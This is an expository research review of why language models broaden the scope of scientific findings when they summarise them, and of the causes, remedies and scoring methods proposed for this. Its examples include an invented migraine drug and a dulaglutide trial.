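The exceptions suggest that models don't simply interpret generics as "most". Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. All 12 models rated "ducks lay eggs" as fully accurate. They also agreed that most engineers are male but judged "engineers are male" inaccurate. That last result may have more to do with avoiding stereotypes than with the meaning of generics.

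Models also favoured properties that seemed characteristic of a category, like laying eggs for ducks, over ones that were merely common, like having a radio for cars. A 2024 study by Zhimin Hu and colleagues had found that models largely failed to make this distinction once prevalence was taken into account. In the new study, seven of the 12 models made it even after the researchers adjusted for prevalence, which is the clearest sign of progress in newer models. The two reasoning models showed the widest gaps between their ratings of the two kinds of property, at more than three points on the seven-point scale.

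On Ryu's 64 generics about properties, however, the acceptance ratings of Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash correlated less strongly with people's ratings (0.68 and 0.58) than those of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024 (0.83).

The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it judged the sentence factually accurate, although models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they considered accurate. Whether the property was dangerous made little difference to the ratings. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues had found that "all" was the best fit for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones, which suggests that alarming properties affect a model's probabilities. But they studied sentences about social groups, so the results may not conflict.

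The small models' explanations provide the best evidence in this study of an "all" reading. Abassy and colleagues compared 549 explanations that ended in rejection with 834 that ended in acceptance. Terms such as "all", "implies all" and "generalization" were much more common in the rejections, so these models seem to have rejected some generics because they interpreted them as claims about every case. When the researchers repeated the surprisal test on the same models, "all" was the best fit for 30–42% of the naturally occurring generics, more than any other option. But another quantifier or the unquantified generic fitted most of these sentences better, so "all" can't be the models' only reading.

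The researchers then changed the small models' internal states while the models processed a question. They found a direction in those states that corresponded to judging a sentence overstated, and pushing the states along it lowered the acceptance rating in all six models. Pushing towards "factually accurate" raised the rating by 0.6 to 2.5 points, while a push of the same size in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. These judgments therefore seem to influence the ratings rather than just accompany them.

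### From reading to writing

None of these studies asked a model to summarise anything. Rating a sentence and producing one are different tasks, so a model could judge correctly that "morvanil reduces migraine days" goes beyond one trial and still write it. In the 2026 survey described earlier, DeepSeek gave findings high generalizability ratings but rarely chose the bare generic as the best wording. Abassy and colleagues also found that the small models' ratings of Ryu's generics correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84, but the probabilities that the same models gave to those sentences correlated at only 0.39 to 0.46.

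It isn't obvious whether a model's interpretation of generics would lead it to write more or fewer of them. A model that took generics to mean "all" and wrote accurately should use fewer, since hardly any treatment works for everyone, while a model that interpreted them very loosely could use them freely without contradicting itself.

An experiment could test whether the way models interpret generics affects how they summarise findings, using the same models and findings for both tasks. Researchers would write 100 short reports of invented trials, so that the models couldn't rely on training data about a real drug. Improvement rates would range from 10% to 90%. In one session, a model would receive the results and rate whether "morvanil reduces migraine days" was acceptable. In a separate session, it would summarise the report. If interpretation affects writing, the models that accept generics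 at low improvement rates should also write more of them.

A correlation could still have another cause, so the researchers should also try to change how the models interpret generics. In half of the prompts, they would tell the models that readers of the summary take "the drug reduces migraine days" to mean that it does so for every patient, and in the other half that readers take it to mean at least some patients. Both versions draw attention to the wording, so a general increase in caution couldn't explain a difference between them. The researchers would first check that the explanations changed the models' ratings. If they did, but the summaries contained just as many generics either way, then misreading generics is probably not why the models write too many.

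## Why do models drop the limits of a finding, and what reduces this?

Models may broaden findings because they copy the way people write about research, or because raters have rewarded them for confident answers. They may also cut qualifiers to save words, or treat a narrow claim as if it were a broad one. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Researchers have tested parts of these explanations on hedges and certainty but hardly at all on scope, and a model that drops "may" doesn't necessarily drop "in adults under 56" for the same reason.

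### Copying how people write about research

A language model learns its next-token probabilities from existing text. If journal highlights and news stories often state findings as generics, a generic will often be the most probable way to end a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have picked up scientists' habit of generalizing, much as they pick up gender and political biases.

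If so, models should broaden claims even before any preference training, and they should do it more in genres where people do. The second prediction has some support. All five models that Belem and colleagues tested changed the certainty of findings more often when rewriting them as news than when paraphrasing them. When paraphrasing, the models changed the certainty of 24–38% of sentences from radiology reports, where doctors hedge routinely, compared with 38–64% of scientific findings. This difference may also arise because a radiology report describes one patient, and the model has never seen a bolder version of the same sentence.

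Models seem to be less reliable than the people they copy, so copying alone doesn't seem to explain the problem. When Belem and colleagues applied their measure to real news stories about the same findings, 24% of the stories differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44–75% of the models' news versions. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had other goals and more context.

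Imitation could still produce more errors than the original texts contain. If 60% of news stories drop a certain hedge, a model that has learned this rate exactly will drop it every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature should then make the problem worse.

The evidence on temperature is contradictory. Belem and colleagues found that models changed certainty 9–20% more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, and most of the extra changes made claims sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalized conclusions at 0 than at 0.7. Lower temperatures favor more probable wording, which may have been bolder in the first test and narrower in the second, but the models and tasks also differed.

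If imitation is the main cause, developers should give models better text to imitate, by fine-tuning them on summaries that keep a study's limits or by putting a few such summaries in the prompt. Belem and colleagues propose both methods for preserving certainty but didn't test them.

### Rewarding confident answers

Raters who compare two summaries may not have read the paper. They can see that "morvanil reduces migraine days" is clear and useful, but not that the trial excluded everyone over 55. If they prefer the summary with that claim, training will make similar sentences more likely, so broadening should increase when the model is trained on raters' preferences.

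The early evidence came from studies of confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached a high or low confidence score to identical answers. Reward models, which predict raters' preferences, gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even for answers that raters had rejected. Belem and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which language models began to favour expressions of certainty after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

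Newer studies follow open models through each stage of training. After the initial training, which produces the "base" model, developers often use three more stages:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software rewards answers it can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

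In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), DPO and RLVR multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's chosen answer was ahead of the alternatives. Later training stages multiplied this lead by two to twenty, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few percentage points.

These results concern a model's confidence in its own answers, but a summary has to convey the authors' confidence in their findings. A model could be certain that a paper's conclusion was "morvanil may reduce migraine days" and still keep the "may" in its summary.

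Preference training can also add hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, using pairs of answers that another model had rated. Across three tests, the number of hedges such as "possibly" and "appears to be" rose from 1,874 to 4,263. Longer answers could explain some of the increase, but the hypothesis predicts a decrease.

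Hedging can raise a model's score when a judge looks for false statements, because "possibly a dog" is never flatly wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalizes excess hedging to prevent this. Each caption can include a set number of hedges without penalty, and each additional hedge cuts the reward by about 10%.

Reward models can learn to favour hedges too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined a reward model whose preferences correlated with the length of an answer (0.34) but barely with its hedges (0.07). After the model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer had 37% more hedges, the correlation with hedges rose to 0.26.

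Preference training therefore seems to make models hedge more or less depending on what raters prefer, and we don't know what raters prefer in research summaries. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, most people who gave an answer chose "this study suggests" over the bare generic, so we can't assume that human raters reward generics. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in about half of its runs. An AI judge with the same tendency could teach other models to write generics.

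Peters and Chin-Yee cite ChatGPT-4.5 as support for the preference hypothesis. They reasoned that models still in development should broaden less than finished ones, and ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview", broadened less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because it rests on one model, and "preview" describes how a company releases a model, not how much preference training it has had. The Claude models broadened least, even though Anthropic also uses preference training.

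If rewards are the problem, developers could change them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards for small models, mostly on maths problems. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models. Rewards based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, produced well-calibrated ones. These rewards penalise a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it. The Brier score is 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence and 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence.

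A similar reward for summaries would have to compare each claim with the source, because rewarding hedges alone would teach models to hedge everything, including results the authors stated firmly.

### Cutting words to save space

The sentence "Morvanil reduced migraine days over 12 weeks in adults aged 18 to 55 with frequent migraine" could end after "days" and still be complete and state the main result. This makes the qualifiers the easiest part to cut. If models drop them for this reason, shorter summaries should drop more of them, and rewrites as long as the original should drop none.

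Belem and colleagues tested both predictions for certainty. Shorter rewrites were indeed more likely to sound more certain than the original. But news versions still increased certainty more than paraphrases did after the researchers adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. Even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, 45–55% sounded more certain for several of the models. Cutting words therefore explains only some of the lost caution.

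Models don't always write as briefly as they could. In *Not too long do read* (2025), most of the models' very short summaries of biomedical papers were significantly longer than the researchers' own, although the prompt set a length limit. When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same research agent, the longer ones tended to overstate their sources slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). The compression hypothesis could still be right, because a longer report may cover more studies and give each one less space.

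As with scientists' own wording, saving space can't explain the changes of tense that account for much of the 2025 score. It better explains a missing dose or follow-up period.

Researchers could test this directly by having one model summarise the same abstracts in 25, 50 and 100 words, then checking whether the main conclusion still named the participants, dose, duration and comparison. They would check only the main conclusion because a longer summary has more room for limits but also more sentences that could be generic. Another group of 50-word summaries would have to state who took part and for how long. If those kept more limits than the ordinary 100-word summaries, reserving space for limits would be a better remedy than allowing more words.

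### Treating narrow claims as broad ones

A model could also drop a limit because the limit barely changes how the model evaluates the claim. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated past-tense findings as about as generalizable as generics, and Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. If so, models that rate generics higher should write more of them, but DeepSeek, which gave the highest generalizability ratings, rarely chose the bare generic.

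Models do not seem more likely to strengthen a finding that matches what they have learned elsewhere. Belem and colleagues asked models how strongly they supported or opposed each finding, and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the changes in certainty. Prior knowledge could still affect scope. For instance, a model might leave out an age limit because it has learned from other trials that a drug works at any age.

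The user's question may also encourage overstatement. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement in answers to questions about which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question implies that one approach is better, so the answer may leave out the conditions in which the other does better. They also noticed it with requests for an overview, where a report could apply one finding to a whole topic.

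These ideas suggest two easy remedies that still need testing. Users could ask "when does each approach work better?" instead of "which approach is better?", and prompts could include an explanation of how readers are likely to interpret a generic claim.

### Forgetting and ironic rebound

Peters and Chin-Yee offer two further explanations, both with less evidence. The first is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages skills a model already had. A model might learn to preserve the limits of a finding, then lose that skill when its developer fine-tunes it for a wider range of tasks. This could explain why some newer models did worse.

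Researchers would need to compare two stages of the same model to show that it forgot how to summarize carefully. GPT-3.5 Turbo is not an early stage of ChatGPT-4o, so the difference between them can't show that ChatGPT-4o forgot anything. If a model had lost the skill completely, instructions also shouldn't restore it. But in the tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, instructions and full sources together more than halved the overstatement by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the models in the 2025 study. These two models seem more likely to have the skill but not use it by default, though a partial loss is still possible. If forgetting does turn out to be a cause, developers could mix examples of careful summaries into the later training.

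Most models broadened findings more when the prompt said "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The other proposal, from Peters and Chin-Yee, is that mentioning inaccuracies may have had an effect similar to what psychologists call an ironic rebound, in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant may think of it more. They say this remains to be tested.

A rebound should affect models in general, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 medical abstracts with the simple prompt and 8 with the accuracy prompt. A drop that small could be chance, though it is still very different from DeepSeek's rise from 29 to 67.

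The step-by-step prompt also counts against the rebound hypothesis. It replaced the warning about inaccuracies with advice to "take a deep breath", yet Claude's count rose to 26 and DeepSeek's to 51, so something other than the warning must have caused those increases.

Belem and colleagues tested a very similar warning in their experiments on certainty. They added "Do not hallucinate" to a prompt that told models to preserve the meaning of a text. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original fell from 25.8% to 24.6%, whereas a rebound should have raised it.

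One simpler explanation for the 2025 result is the length of the summaries, which the study didn't adjust for. Another is that a model may interpret "inaccuracies" as false statements about the world. "Statins reduce heart attacks" is not false, so a warning about inaccuracies would not rule it out, even if the source described only one trial.

Four prompts could separate these explanations:

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
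|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in general | Be accurate | Do not introduce inaccuracies |
| Scope | Keep each claim as narrow as it is in the text | Do not broaden any claim |

All the summaries would have the same length. If there is a rebound, the negatively worded prompts should do worse than their positive counterparts, and users should avoid negative wording. If the models misunderstood what kind of accuracy the user wanted, both prompts about scope should do better than both prompts about accuracy.

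### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The remedies below are in rough order of how well the evidence supports them.

| Remedy | Result so far | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full sources plus instructions to match claims to evidence | Overstated conclusions fell by more than half | Reports on AI research, not summaries of one paper |
| Second pass with a list of what the study didn't test | Caught 4 of 5 overreaching sentences | The researchers wrote the rules after seeing the errors |
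| Instruction to preserve certainty | Fewer changes in certainty | Did not test scope |
| Temperature 0 | Fewer generalized conclusions in one test, more inflated certainty in another | The tests disagree |
| Retrieving related abstracts | Almost no change in automatic scores | The scores didn't match human ratings of unsupported claims |
| Instruction to use the past tense | Untested | Lay readers may generalise anyway |
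| General request for accuracy | More generalized summaries from five of six models | Only one wording |

The experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues is the most useful because it tested the instructions and the full documents separately and together. With the instructions alone, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5. With the instructions and full documents together, it fell to 12% and 25%, below the 20% and 34% or so expected if the two effects had simply added. A model can report a limit only if the text it is given includes it, and even then it may leave it out unless prompted to include it.

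The researchers add that the revised claims usually kept the same takeaway and became less absolute. But in one of their examples, about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge, the advice itself changed. The original report advised against permanently freezing the parts of a model that store important knowledge, whereas the revised report listed freezing as an option. The sources supported freezing, so this change was a correction.

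Instructions about certainty need to be specific too. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news versions. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. But about 40% of the rewrites still raised or lowered the certainty, so this balance doesn't help someone who reads only one.

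The prompt for lay summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs the model to write "may be associated with" rather than "causes" where the source paper does, and to keep sample sizes and confidence intervals. A similarly specific rule for clinical trials could require the participants, dose, duration and comparison to appear in the same sentence as the result. This would cover omissions that the instruction "be accurate" leaves to the model's judgment.

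A second pass works only if the checker has the right information. Nguyen and Bagci's checking agent had passed the claim about "linear classifiers" because of its ledger, but flagged it when it read the finished paper without the ledger. In the later version, software rejected any sentence that used a term from the list of what the study hadn't tested, unless the sentence cited other work, presented the term as a limit or named what the study had tested. Once it had the list, this software check needed no further model calls. It caught two of the five overreaching sentences and wrongly flagged 12 acceptable ones, both fewer than the full check.

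Asking a model to improve its draft helps much less if it doesn't have the sources. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports and scored the results for overall quality. With no extra material, scores rose by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5, which could be chance. With the cited documents, they rose by 4.1 and 9.7. Extracts for and against each claim worked at least as well, raising scores by 4.4 and 12.0, although they were only about a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents. These scores don't measure scope, but they suggest that a checker should see the evidence both for and against a claim.

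Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that chatbot developers use "shadow prompting", in which software changes the user's prompt before the model receives it, so that users get past-tense summaries without having to ask. This would almost certainly improve a model's score in their test, because the score follows tense so closely. But it might do little for readers, because laypeople in the surveys rated past-tense findings as nearly or exactly as broad as generics. "Morvanil prevented migraines" still leaves out the placebo group and the people who didn't improve.

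### One model before and after preference training

Nobody seems to have tested whether preference training makes models broaden the scope of findings. Researchers could test this by comparing the public versions of open models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both models, and gave the base versions three worked examples first because base models often answer questions badly. In a test of summaries, a base model might copy the tense and scope of the examples, so every version should get the same examples, half with broad conclusions and half with narrow ones.

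*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared training stages on identical text by generating summaries with the final model and measuring the probability each earlier version assigned to them. It examined whether training made a model favour unfaithful summaries, but the same method would work for scope. Each pair of summaries would differ in one respect, such as "reduced" and "reduces", or "adults with frequent migraine" and "people with migraine". Longer sentences tend to be less probable because they have more tokens, so researchers would measure how the probability gap within each pair changed from one stage to the next.

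| When the model starts to favour the broader version | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Imitation of existing text |
| After SFT | The example answers |
| After DPO | The preferences in the training data |
| After RLVR | Rewards for answers that software can check |

A larger gap after DPO would not be enough to show that the preference ratings caused it. Later training tends to make models favour their existing choices more strongly, as the growing leads in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* show. Suppose a base model favours "reduces" over "reduced" by 60% to 40%. If training multiplied that lead by five, measured in log-odds, the split would become about 88% to 12%, even if the ratings had nothing to do with scope. The researchers should therefore also check pairs where the base model favoured the narrower version. A general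 strengthening would increase the narrower version's lead too, while a learned preference for broad claims would shrink or reverse it.

The comparison could show at which stage the change happened, but not what the raters liked about the broader summaries. To find out, researchers could show raters pairs of summaries that differ only in scope, and give half of the raters the original paper as well. If raters preferred the broader summary only when they hadn't seen the paper, developers could reduce the problem by giving every rater the paper. If raters preferred it either way, developers would have to tell them to penalise summaries that omit a finding's limits, or stop relying on raters' preferences for this part of the training.

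## How should a test of summaries score broadened claims?

Every experiment proposed so far needs a way to tell whether a summary is broader than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers reuse their method, in which a model summarises scientific texts, coders classify the texts and summaries as generalized or restricted, and testers compare the two sets of labels to get a score. But a single present-tense conclusion is enough to make a text "generalized", so testers can't tell from the score whether a summary changed a verb or dropped an age limit. A better test could keep these steps and have the coders record more detail.

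### Choosing the sources

A summary can broaden only a restricted conclusion, so the test needs many sources that have one. The 2025 study had 80 such sources among its medical abstracts but only 12 among its multidisciplinary ones. The test also needs sources with generalized conclusions, to distinguish a model that tends to broaden claims from one that changes their scope in both directions.

With about 100 sources of each kind, the margin of error on either rate would be at most 10 percentage points. If one in five medical abstracts is generalized, as in 2025, testers would have to check about 500 to find 100 generalized ones. They could save time by taking the generalized ones from *Nature* and *Science*, but then any difference between the two groups might be due to their subject matter.

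Testers should also include papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and report the results separately. A model is less likely to have seen news stories about a recent paper during training, but the paper's authors are more likely to have edited it with a model. Jang and colleagues found fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release, though they don't claim that other fields changed in the same way. If medicine did, abstracts from 2026 would have fewer hedges for a model to drop than abstracts from 2021, so a model could score better on the 2026 abstracts without being more careful.

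Test designers also have to decide which part of a paper to compare a summary with. In Thelwall's study, the model often rated a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Thelwall also cites earlier work on Spanish business journals, which found more hedging in discussions than in conclusions. A fair test compares the summary with whatever text the summarizing model received. If the model received a full article that states its result several times, the summary should count as broader only if it goes beyond the boldest version.

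### Comparing one claim at a time

Coders would next split each summary into separate claims and match each one with the claim it reports. They should count any summary claim with no match separately, as an addition. They would then compare the claims in each matched pair on nine features. The examples below use morvanil, the invented migraine drug.

| Feature | Source | Broader summary |
|---|---|---|
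| Quantifier | 60% of participants improved | Participants improved |
| Population | Adults with frequent migraine | People with migraine |
| Condition or dose | 50 mg a day | No dose |
| Time | Over 12 weeks | No period |
| Comparison | More than on placebo | No comparison |
| Tense | Reduced | Reduces |
| Hedge or attribution | The study suggests that morvanil works | Morvanil works |
| Causal strength | Was associated with fewer migraines | Prevented migraines |
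| Recommendation | Reduced migraine days | Doctors should prescribe it |

Dropping a hedge makes a claim more certain, and adding a causal verb makes it stronger, but neither changes who the claim covers. Coding each kind of change separately lets readers of the results decide which ones they care about.

A summary may also state a limit in a different sentence from the claim it applies to. "The trial gave adults morvanil for 12 weeks. It reduced migraine days" keeps the 12-week limit, although the second sentence doesn't mention it. Coders should record whether each limit is in the same sentence as the claim, elsewhere in the summary or missing. Only a missing limit counts as a loss, but a limit in another sentence disappears if somebody copies the claim on its own.

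For each limit, such as a dose or a period, the testers can then calculate a loss rate:

loss rate = claims whose summary drops or widens the limit ÷ claims whose source states it

Suppose 40 of 100 source claims give a dose and the summaries drop it from 30 of them. The loss rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 claims would give 30%, which makes the model look better because it includes the 60 claims that never gave a dose.

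Testers shouldn't add the nine features together. In a total, changing "reduced" to "reduces" would count as much as leaving out the placebo group.

### What the net count hides

Claim-by-claim coding takes time, and the published counts from 2025 only label whole texts. Even so, those counts are more informative as two rates:

broadening rate = restricted sources whose summaries contain a generalized conclusion ÷ all restricted sources

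narrowing rate = generalized sources whose summaries contain only restricted conclusions ÷ all generalized sources

The table shows the results of both formulas for the 100 medical abstracts and the simple prompt. The last column is the overall count that Peters and Chin-Yee report.

| Model | Broadening rate | Narrowing rate | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71/80 (88.8%) | 2/20 (10%) | +69 |
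| ChatGPT-4o | 48/80 (60%) | 3/20 (15%) | +45 |
| DeepSeek | 29/80 (36.3%) | 3/20 (15%) | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26/80 (32.5%) | 5/20 (25%) | +21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22/80 (27.5%) | 2/20 (10%) | +20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14/80 (17.5%) | 3/20 (15%) | +11 |

With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 26 of the 80 restricted abstracts (32.5%) and narrowed 7 of the 20 generalized ones (35%). These rates are almost equal. The net count of +19, which could be read as a mild tendency to broaden, is positive mainly because the set had four times as many abstracts to broaden as to narrow.

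The mix of sources can even hide a strong tendency to broaden claims. If ChatGPT-4o had the same two rates on a set of 20 restricted and 80 generalized abstracts, it would broaden 12 and narrow 12, for a net count of zero.

The rates also make it easier to compare old and new models. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 92 restricted abstracts in the full set, or 45%. This is lower than ChatGPT-4o's 60%, but higher than the rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4.5 and both newer Claude models. The comparison isn't exact, because 12 of the 92 abstracts weren't medical.

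The narrowing rates are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 generalized abstracts. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 20 runs from about 5% to 36%, compared with 49% to 70% for ChatGPT-4o's broadening rate.

The two rates also aren't equally easy to raise. One new generalized conclusion is enough to broaden a text, but a summary only counts as narrowed if it has no generalized conclusions left. Suppose every abstract has three conclusions, either all restricted or all generalized, and a model has a 30% chance of changing the scope of each one. It would broaden 66% of the restricted abstracts and narrow only 3% of the generalized ones, even though it is equally likely to change a conclusion in either direction. Equal rates for whole texts therefore don't prove that a model is balanced. Coding individual claims avoids this problem.

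### Scoring a summary of a diabetes trial

To show how the feature sheet works, the table compares LLaMA 3.3's sentence calling the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" with the conclusion of the trial's abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee quote both.

| Feature | Abstract's conclusion | LLaMA 3.3's sentence | Importance to a prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | None | None | No change |
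| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes | Low |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing | Low |
| Time | 26 weeks | Missing | High |
| Comparison | Placebo | Missing | High |
| Tense | "Was" | "Is" | Low |
| Hedge or attribution | None | None | No change |
| Causal strength | Causal | Causal | No change |
| Recommendation | None | "Treatment option" | Unclear |

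Leaving out the 26 weeks is worse than leaving out the dose, which a doctor would have to look up before prescribing the drug anyway. According to *Pediatric diabetes update* (Gujral and Rapaport, 2022), participants' glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, tended to rise again in the second half of the year-long study. The suspected reason was that their diabetes was progressing quickly. A doctor who read only LLaMA's sentence might expect the early improvement to last.

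The comparison matters because doctors have other drugs to choose from. Gujral and Rapaport mention two similar ones, liraglutide and exenatide, that regulators had recently approved for young people. A trial against placebo can't show whether dulaglutide works better than either.

"Treatment option" is hard to code because it could mean only that the drug is available, or it could be mild advice to use it. Peters and Chin-Yee cite almost the same phrase, from DeepSeek's summary of the leg procedure, as an example of a description that became a recommendation. Coders would need a written rule for such phrases before they start.

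The nine features also miss two important changes. LLaMA added the word "safe" and left out the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Without that finding, a doctor who has seen similar drugs help adults lose weight might well expect this one to do the same. The sheet therefore needs a tenth feature for outcomes that a summary adds or drops.

Whether "safe" is an addition depends on which text the summary is compared with. The abstract's conclusion doesn't mention safety, but its results section reports more stomach and bowel problems with dulaglutide than with placebo, and a safety profile consistent with the one in adults. If the comparison is with the whole abstract, LLaMA turned a qualified result into an unqualified one.

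LLaMA could have kept the most important limits in about the same space. "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, without affecting BMI" is two words longer than LLaMA's sentence. That sentence comes from a longer summary, though, so coders would have to check whether the missing details appear elsewhere in it.

### Was the broader claim justified?

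The feature sheet measures how faithful a summary is to its source. Whether the evidence warrants a claim should be judged separately, preferably by people who know the medical evidence and don't know which claim came from the model. They should judge the source's claim as well as the summary's, since either could overstate the evidence. They also need a cut-off date for the evidence they consider, because later research can justify a claim that was premature when the paper came out.

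"Effective and safe" should count as two claims here. The evidence for "effective" is good. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes in Youth*, a review, reports that 51% of participants on dulaglutide got their glycated haemoglobin below 7%, compared with 14% on placebo. *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* (Archdeacon, November 2022) recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve dulaglutide for patients aged 10 and over, alongside diet and exercise. LLaMA wrote its summary more than two years later. A warrant coder could therefore accept "effective" for that age group, even though a fidelity coder would mark the sentence as broader than its source.

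The word "safe" is harder to score. The US label, as reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Trulicity (dulaglutide)*, describes the drug's safety and effectiveness as "established" from age 10. But it cites the same trial of 154 young people, only about 100 of whom took dulaglutide in the first 26 weeks. If none of those 100 had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Under its label, dulaglutide is also contraindicated for people with a personal or family history of medullary thyroid cancer and for people with MEN 2, a rare inherited condition. According to the boxed warning in FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug causes thyroid tumours in rats, and it is not known whether it does so in humans. Calling it "safe" is reasonable if that means the benefits outweigh the risks for most eligible patients. It is wrong for the patients covered by the warning,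 which supports Peters and Chin-Yee's concern about unsafe prescribing, although a doctor would normally see the warning before prescribing.

### Can software do the scoring?

Coding ten features for thousands of claims would take people a long time. Three systems from 2026 automate related tasks, but none was built to compare a summary with its source.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score how far claims in a paper's abstract and introduction go beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. They collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models picked out the relevant evidence and gave each claim a score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). Adding the papers' peer reviews to the prompt raised the scores by 0.028 on average.

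James and colleagues rewrote one claim several times, keeping the evidence the same, to see how wording affects the score. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof, while one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The versions differ in how certain they sound and what kind of evidence they claim, so the example doesn't show how well the system detects a missing population or dose.

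Two people with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed with the models' at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. James and colleagues call this substantial, but it is slightly below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They also trained a smaller model to predict the average of other models' scores. Its predictions had a concordance of 0.578 with those averages, where 1 is perfect, but this doesn't measure agreement with people.

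RIGOURATE could still help test summaries if testers scored the source's claim and the summary's claim against the same evidence, then subtracted the source's score from the summary's. A positive difference would suggest that the summary claimed more than the source. But the trained model's scores were off by 0.15 on average, so small differences would mean little unless its errors on the two claims were similar enough to cancel out.

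Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) note in *CalBrief* that a narrow scope doesn't make a conclusion weak. "Morvanil reduced migraine days over 12 weeks in adults with frequent migraine" can have strong support, even though it applies to few people. A scorer that treated narrow claims as weak would mark down the most careful summaries.

CalBrief contains 96 conclusions drawn from 16 small collections of AI papers. People labelled the support for 61 of them "moderate" and for 35 "weak". Two annotators agreed on all 12 strength labels they both assigned, but with so few items the true agreement rate could be as low as 74%. They agreed on only one of four labels for a finer distinction, the type of mismatch between a benchmark and the ability it was supposed to measure.

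Their automated scorer matched the human label for only 3 of the 96 conclusions, while always answering "moderate" would have matched 61. It downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions, often because a collection lacked evidence about some wider question that the conclusion didn't address. A version with an explicit rule against downgrading for scope matched only one human label.

Much of the trouble came from the labels on offer. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the same conclusions directly. With only "moderate" and "weak" to choose from, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight, was 0.53. Adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" lowered it to 0.22. Part of that drop is artificial, since the human labels never included the two new options. Counting both as "weak" gave Claude Sonnet a score of 0.65 in its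 best condition, above the 0.56 it got when offered only two labels, but GPT-4o and Gemini Flash didn't benefit. Anyone who gives a model scorer a "can't tell" option should check how often people would choose it for the same claims.

The closest match to the feature sheet is a list of 12 warning signs from Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, a system that drafts systematic reviews of medical research. Seven of them correspond to features on the sheet:

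- claims that go beyond the study population
- long-term conclusions from a short follow-up
- superiority over a treatment that nobody tested
- causal language for studies that weren't randomised
- certain language for uncertain findings
- recommendations that don't mention the quality of the evidence
- claims about outcomes that the studies didn't measure.

The list doesn't cover quantifiers, doses, tense or attribution. But it does include treating a small study's failure to find an effect as proof that there is none, which the sheet would miss. ChatGPT-3.5's sentence about coffee and extra heartbeats came close to making this mistake.

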